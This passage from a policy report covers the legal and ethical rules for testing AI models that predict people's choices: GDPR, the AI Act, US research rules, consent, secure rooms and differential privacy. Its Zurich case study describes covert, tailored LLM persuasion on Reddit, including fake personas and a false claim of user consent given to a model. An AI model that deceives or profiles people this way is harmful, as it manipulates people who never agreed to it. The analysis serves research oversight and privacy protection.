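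The rules are stricter for data that reveal someone's health, religion, politics, ethnicity or sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that data such as a spouse's name also count if someone could deduce one of these facts from them. A model that infers a participant's politics from their purchases is therefore probably processing sensitive data, even if nobody asked it to. Legitimate interests alone don't permit this. Evaluators would normally need explicit consent, or a national or EU law that allows it for research.

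Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. An evaluator who only compares forecasts with what people went on to do makes no decision about them. But in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An evaluator who works with a bank should therefore keep forecasts about borrowing from the staff and software that approve loans.

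### Whether testing a model counts as research

The GDPR gives researchers more freedom. They can often reuse data collected for another purpose, and they may refuse to delete a person's data if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it (Bilgi University, 2021). In return, Article 89, reproduced on GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* page, requires them to collect no more data than they need and to use data that can't identify anyone if such data would serve the purpose.

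It isn't settled whether a developer's safety test counts as scientific research. In April 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidance, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). According to Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research*, the guidance covers commercial research and research that uses AI, and gives six factors for deciding what qualifies. A university that runs a choice-prediction study and publishes the method has a good case for qualifying, and a stronger one than a company that privately runs the same test on its tenth model.

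The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. The Commission's version includes research with a commercial aim but doesn't mention AI. According to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), some amendments from members of the European Parliament would confirm that developing and testing AI systems can be research, while others from the far left and far right would exclude developing or training AI. The research funders' association Science Europe, in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, wants the definition to depend on how people do the research instead of on whether it might lead to innovation, and to include studies that repeat earlier work. Including repeat studies would help evaluators who run the same test on each new model.

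### Records without names

Evaluators may also want to give an outside laboratory records that carry codes instead of names. Data protection lawyers call such data pseudonymised, because someone holds a key that links the codes to people. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice on a case of this kind. An EU agency had asked shareholders and creditors of a failed bank for comments, then passed coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them.

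The Court decided that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. The agency still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on what the agency itself knew when it collected the comments. The Court also held that a person's opinions are necessarily information about that person.

The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same concept of personal data as the GDPR. Under the ruling, evaluators could send coded questionnaire answers to a laboratory if they told the participants first, and the laboratory might then have few duties of its own. Coded interviews are riskier. If a language model can identify the interviewees for a few dollars each, a laboratory would struggle to argue that it has no realistic way to do so. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*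 (2026), whether data are anonymous also depends on who holds them, as Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* (2026).

The Commission wanted the Omnibus to go further and state in the GDPR that data need not be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. EU governments rejected that change when they agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. They also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, which Rudl (2026) criticises in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as a weakening of data protection.

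None of this is law yet. Parliament has to agree on its position before it can negotiate with the governments, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes. In December the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest party group had paused the talks. An evaluator who starts a study now should follow the existing GDPR.

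### The AI Act

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, if significant harm results or is likely. A separate ban covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. In June 2026 the EU simplified parts of the Act but kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

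These rules allow evaluators to measure predictions and to send people truthful reminders about unused subscriptions. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a developer can't use the exemption to justify an experiment likely to cost real people their savings.

The Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A product that scored officials on whether they would take a bribe could fall under that ban, so a laboratory measuring this ability would have to keep the system out of use and get legal advice.

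### What US law permits

The Common Rule, the main US research regulation, applies to studies that the federal government conducts or funds. An ethics board normally has to approve the study, and participants have to give informed consent. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that tests its own model with its own money, though many universities apply it to all their research.

The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance. An experiment with a single reminder about subscriptions might qualify, but one that combined four weeks of decisions with records from people's phones probably wouldn't. If researchers just study existing data, the rule applies only when the information is private and they can readily tell whose it is. A university could therefore probably study public trades on Polymarket without asking the traders. Federal agencies must periodically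 reconsider which technologies make information identifiable, and the results of Lermen and colleagues are a reason to do so soon.

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but about twenty states have passed their own, mostly for larger businesses. California counts inferences about someone's preferences, psychology and behaviour as personal information, so residents can ask a large company for the profile it has inferred about them. Most of the other state laws let people opt out of profiling used in important decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, and require consent to use sensitive data. These laws typically exempt research that meets the Common Rule's standards, so an evaluator with an ethics board's approval may have more freedom than a product team at the same company.

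### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee can approve a study that outrages its participants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some of their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

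For some of the comments, a language model read the target's posting history and inferred their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model then tailored the reply to those traits. In their instructions to a model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic and that the danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said that they had read every comment before posting it and that an ethics committee at the university had approved the project.

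The moderators replied that nobody needed to experiment on people who had not agreed to it. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts, without contacting its members. They also objected that the researchers had switched to tailoring arguments to individuals without consulting the committee again. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

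The researchers were right that people may argue differently if they know a reply could come from a machine. But they could have recruited forum members who agreed to receive some AI replies over the next few months without being told which ones. They also didn't need false identities to measure persuasion. Their draft suggests that tailoring the replies, the most intrusive part of the study, added very little. Tailored replies changed the poster's view 18 percent of the time, and untailored ones 17 percent.

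A prediction test needs much less secrecy. Participants can know that a model is forecasting their choices, as long as they don't see the forecasts.

### Comparing the practical options

Evaluators can protect people in several ways, and most of these make the test less realistic.

| Option | What it protects | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel with a right to withdraw | People's choice about whether to take part | Volunteers may differ from likely victims, and may behave differently because they know about the study |
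| Secure room that the model comes to | The records, since only scores leave the room | Little, except that the model can't search the web as a fraudster could |
| Pseudonymous public traces | Names, as long as nobody re-identifies the accounts | The choices are real but cover one narrow activity, and some accounts are bots |
| Invented people | Everyone, if the records aren't based on real ones | There is no real choice to check a forecast against |
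| Differential privacy | Each participant, against anyone who studies the published results | Random noise, which matters most in small groups |

**Consent** has to cover more than one set of questions because a digital twin can answer any question, including ones the participant would refuse. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the twins built by Park and colleagues, calls for monitoring and consent mechanisms because the twins hold sensitive data and can mimic people. A consent form should therefore specify which kinds of choices the model will predict, who will see the results and when the evaluators will delete the records.

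Withdrawal is simple while the records are in one place, because the evaluators can delete a person's data and recalculate the scores. It is harder once they have fine-tuned a model on the data, since the only sure way to remove one person's influence is to train the model again without that person's data. After publication, withdrawal is practically impossible because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. The dataset behind Columbia's digital twins, for example, has about 15,000 downloads.

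Participants also can't consent for the people who write to them. A woman's message history may include messages from her brother about his debts. Evaluators could delete everything other people wrote, but they might then lose the information that would have predicted her choice, such as her brother's promise to lend her money.

**Secure rooms** are computer systems in which researchers can analyse records but not copy them. Statistics agencies in several countries already run them. In a Dutch contest called PreFer, teams used survey and population records to predict who would have a child within three years. They could work with the population records only inside the national statistics agency's secure system. This arrangement is close to what a choice-prediction test needs, because the outcomes are real and important and the data never leave the system.

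Developers don't want to hand over a model's weights, and evaluators shouldn't send the records to a developer's servers. An open model can run inside the room. For a closed model, both sides could use hardware that encrypts the weights and the records so that even the machine's operator can't read them. Outsiders would then have to trust the operator's account of the test, though an independent auditor could inspect the room. Evaluators should also withhold scores for very small groups, since the accuracy for a group of one reveals whether that person did what the model predicted.

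**Public traces** are cheap to collect and record choices with real stakes. Yang and colleagues built their Polymarket benchmark without recruiting anyone. They did not try to link wallets to people, and their documentation rules out using the data to identify owners or target individuals. They also warn that the ability the benchmark measures could be used for manipulation or surveillance. But the files are public, so a fraudster can download them and ignore the documentation, and the traders never had a chance to refuse to be included.

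The GDPR applies to personal data even when they are public. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern companies that collect training data, but much of the advice suits evaluators too. It includes setting precise limits on what to collect, avoiding websites that clearly oppose scraping, and replacing real data with artificial data where possible.

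**Invented people** let evaluators check whether their prompts work and whether a model refuses to make predictions, without exposing anyone. Evaluators can't use them to measure how accurately a model predicts real people's choices. If one language model generates a profile of a woman who accepts a loan, a second model that predicts her choice has only matched the first model's output, which models with the same stereotypes would often do. Evaluators can make artificial records more realistic by generating them from real ones, but then they have to check that the generator hasn't copied anyone's details.

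### What differential privacy can and can't do

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except for one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

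A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. If ε is 1, the same change can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a model predicts one decision for each of 1,000 people, and the evaluators want to publish how many predictions were right. One person's record can change that number by at most 1, so the evaluators can get the guarantee by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε. With ε at 1, the noise is typically about 1.4 predictions, or 0.14 percentage points of accuracy, which hardly matters. For a subgroup of 100 people, the same noise is 1.4 percentage points, about as large as the gains the evaluators hope to detect.

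Each published result also weakens the protection. Ten results with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 10, which means that together they can be up to about 22,000 times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. Evaluators who want to test many models on the same people therefore have to limit what they publish.

Training a model with differential privacy makes it hard to tell from the model's weights whether a particular person was in the training data or what their record said. But the model can still learn general patterns, such as that people with overdue rent tend to accept loans. If a lender later puts a woman's messages into the prompt, the model can apply that pattern to her. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this because it protects only the training records, and she may never have been in them.

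Applying differential privacy to the prompt would defeat the purpose of the forecast. The guarantee would require the model to give nearly the same answer whatever the woman's record said, and a personalisation gain exists only if the answer depends on the record. Suppose half of all people choose A, and each person's record reveals their choice perfectly. A forecaster whose answer is ε-differentially private with respect to the record can be right with a probability of at most

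e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

That is 52.5 percent when ε is 0.1 and 73 percent when ε is 1, compared with 100 percent for a forecaster who reads the record. A lender or fraudster who already has the woman's messages has no reason to accept that loss. Differential privacy can therefore protect the people who take part in an evaluation, but the only way to stop a fraudster from using the woman's messages to predict what she will do is to keep the fraudster from getting them.
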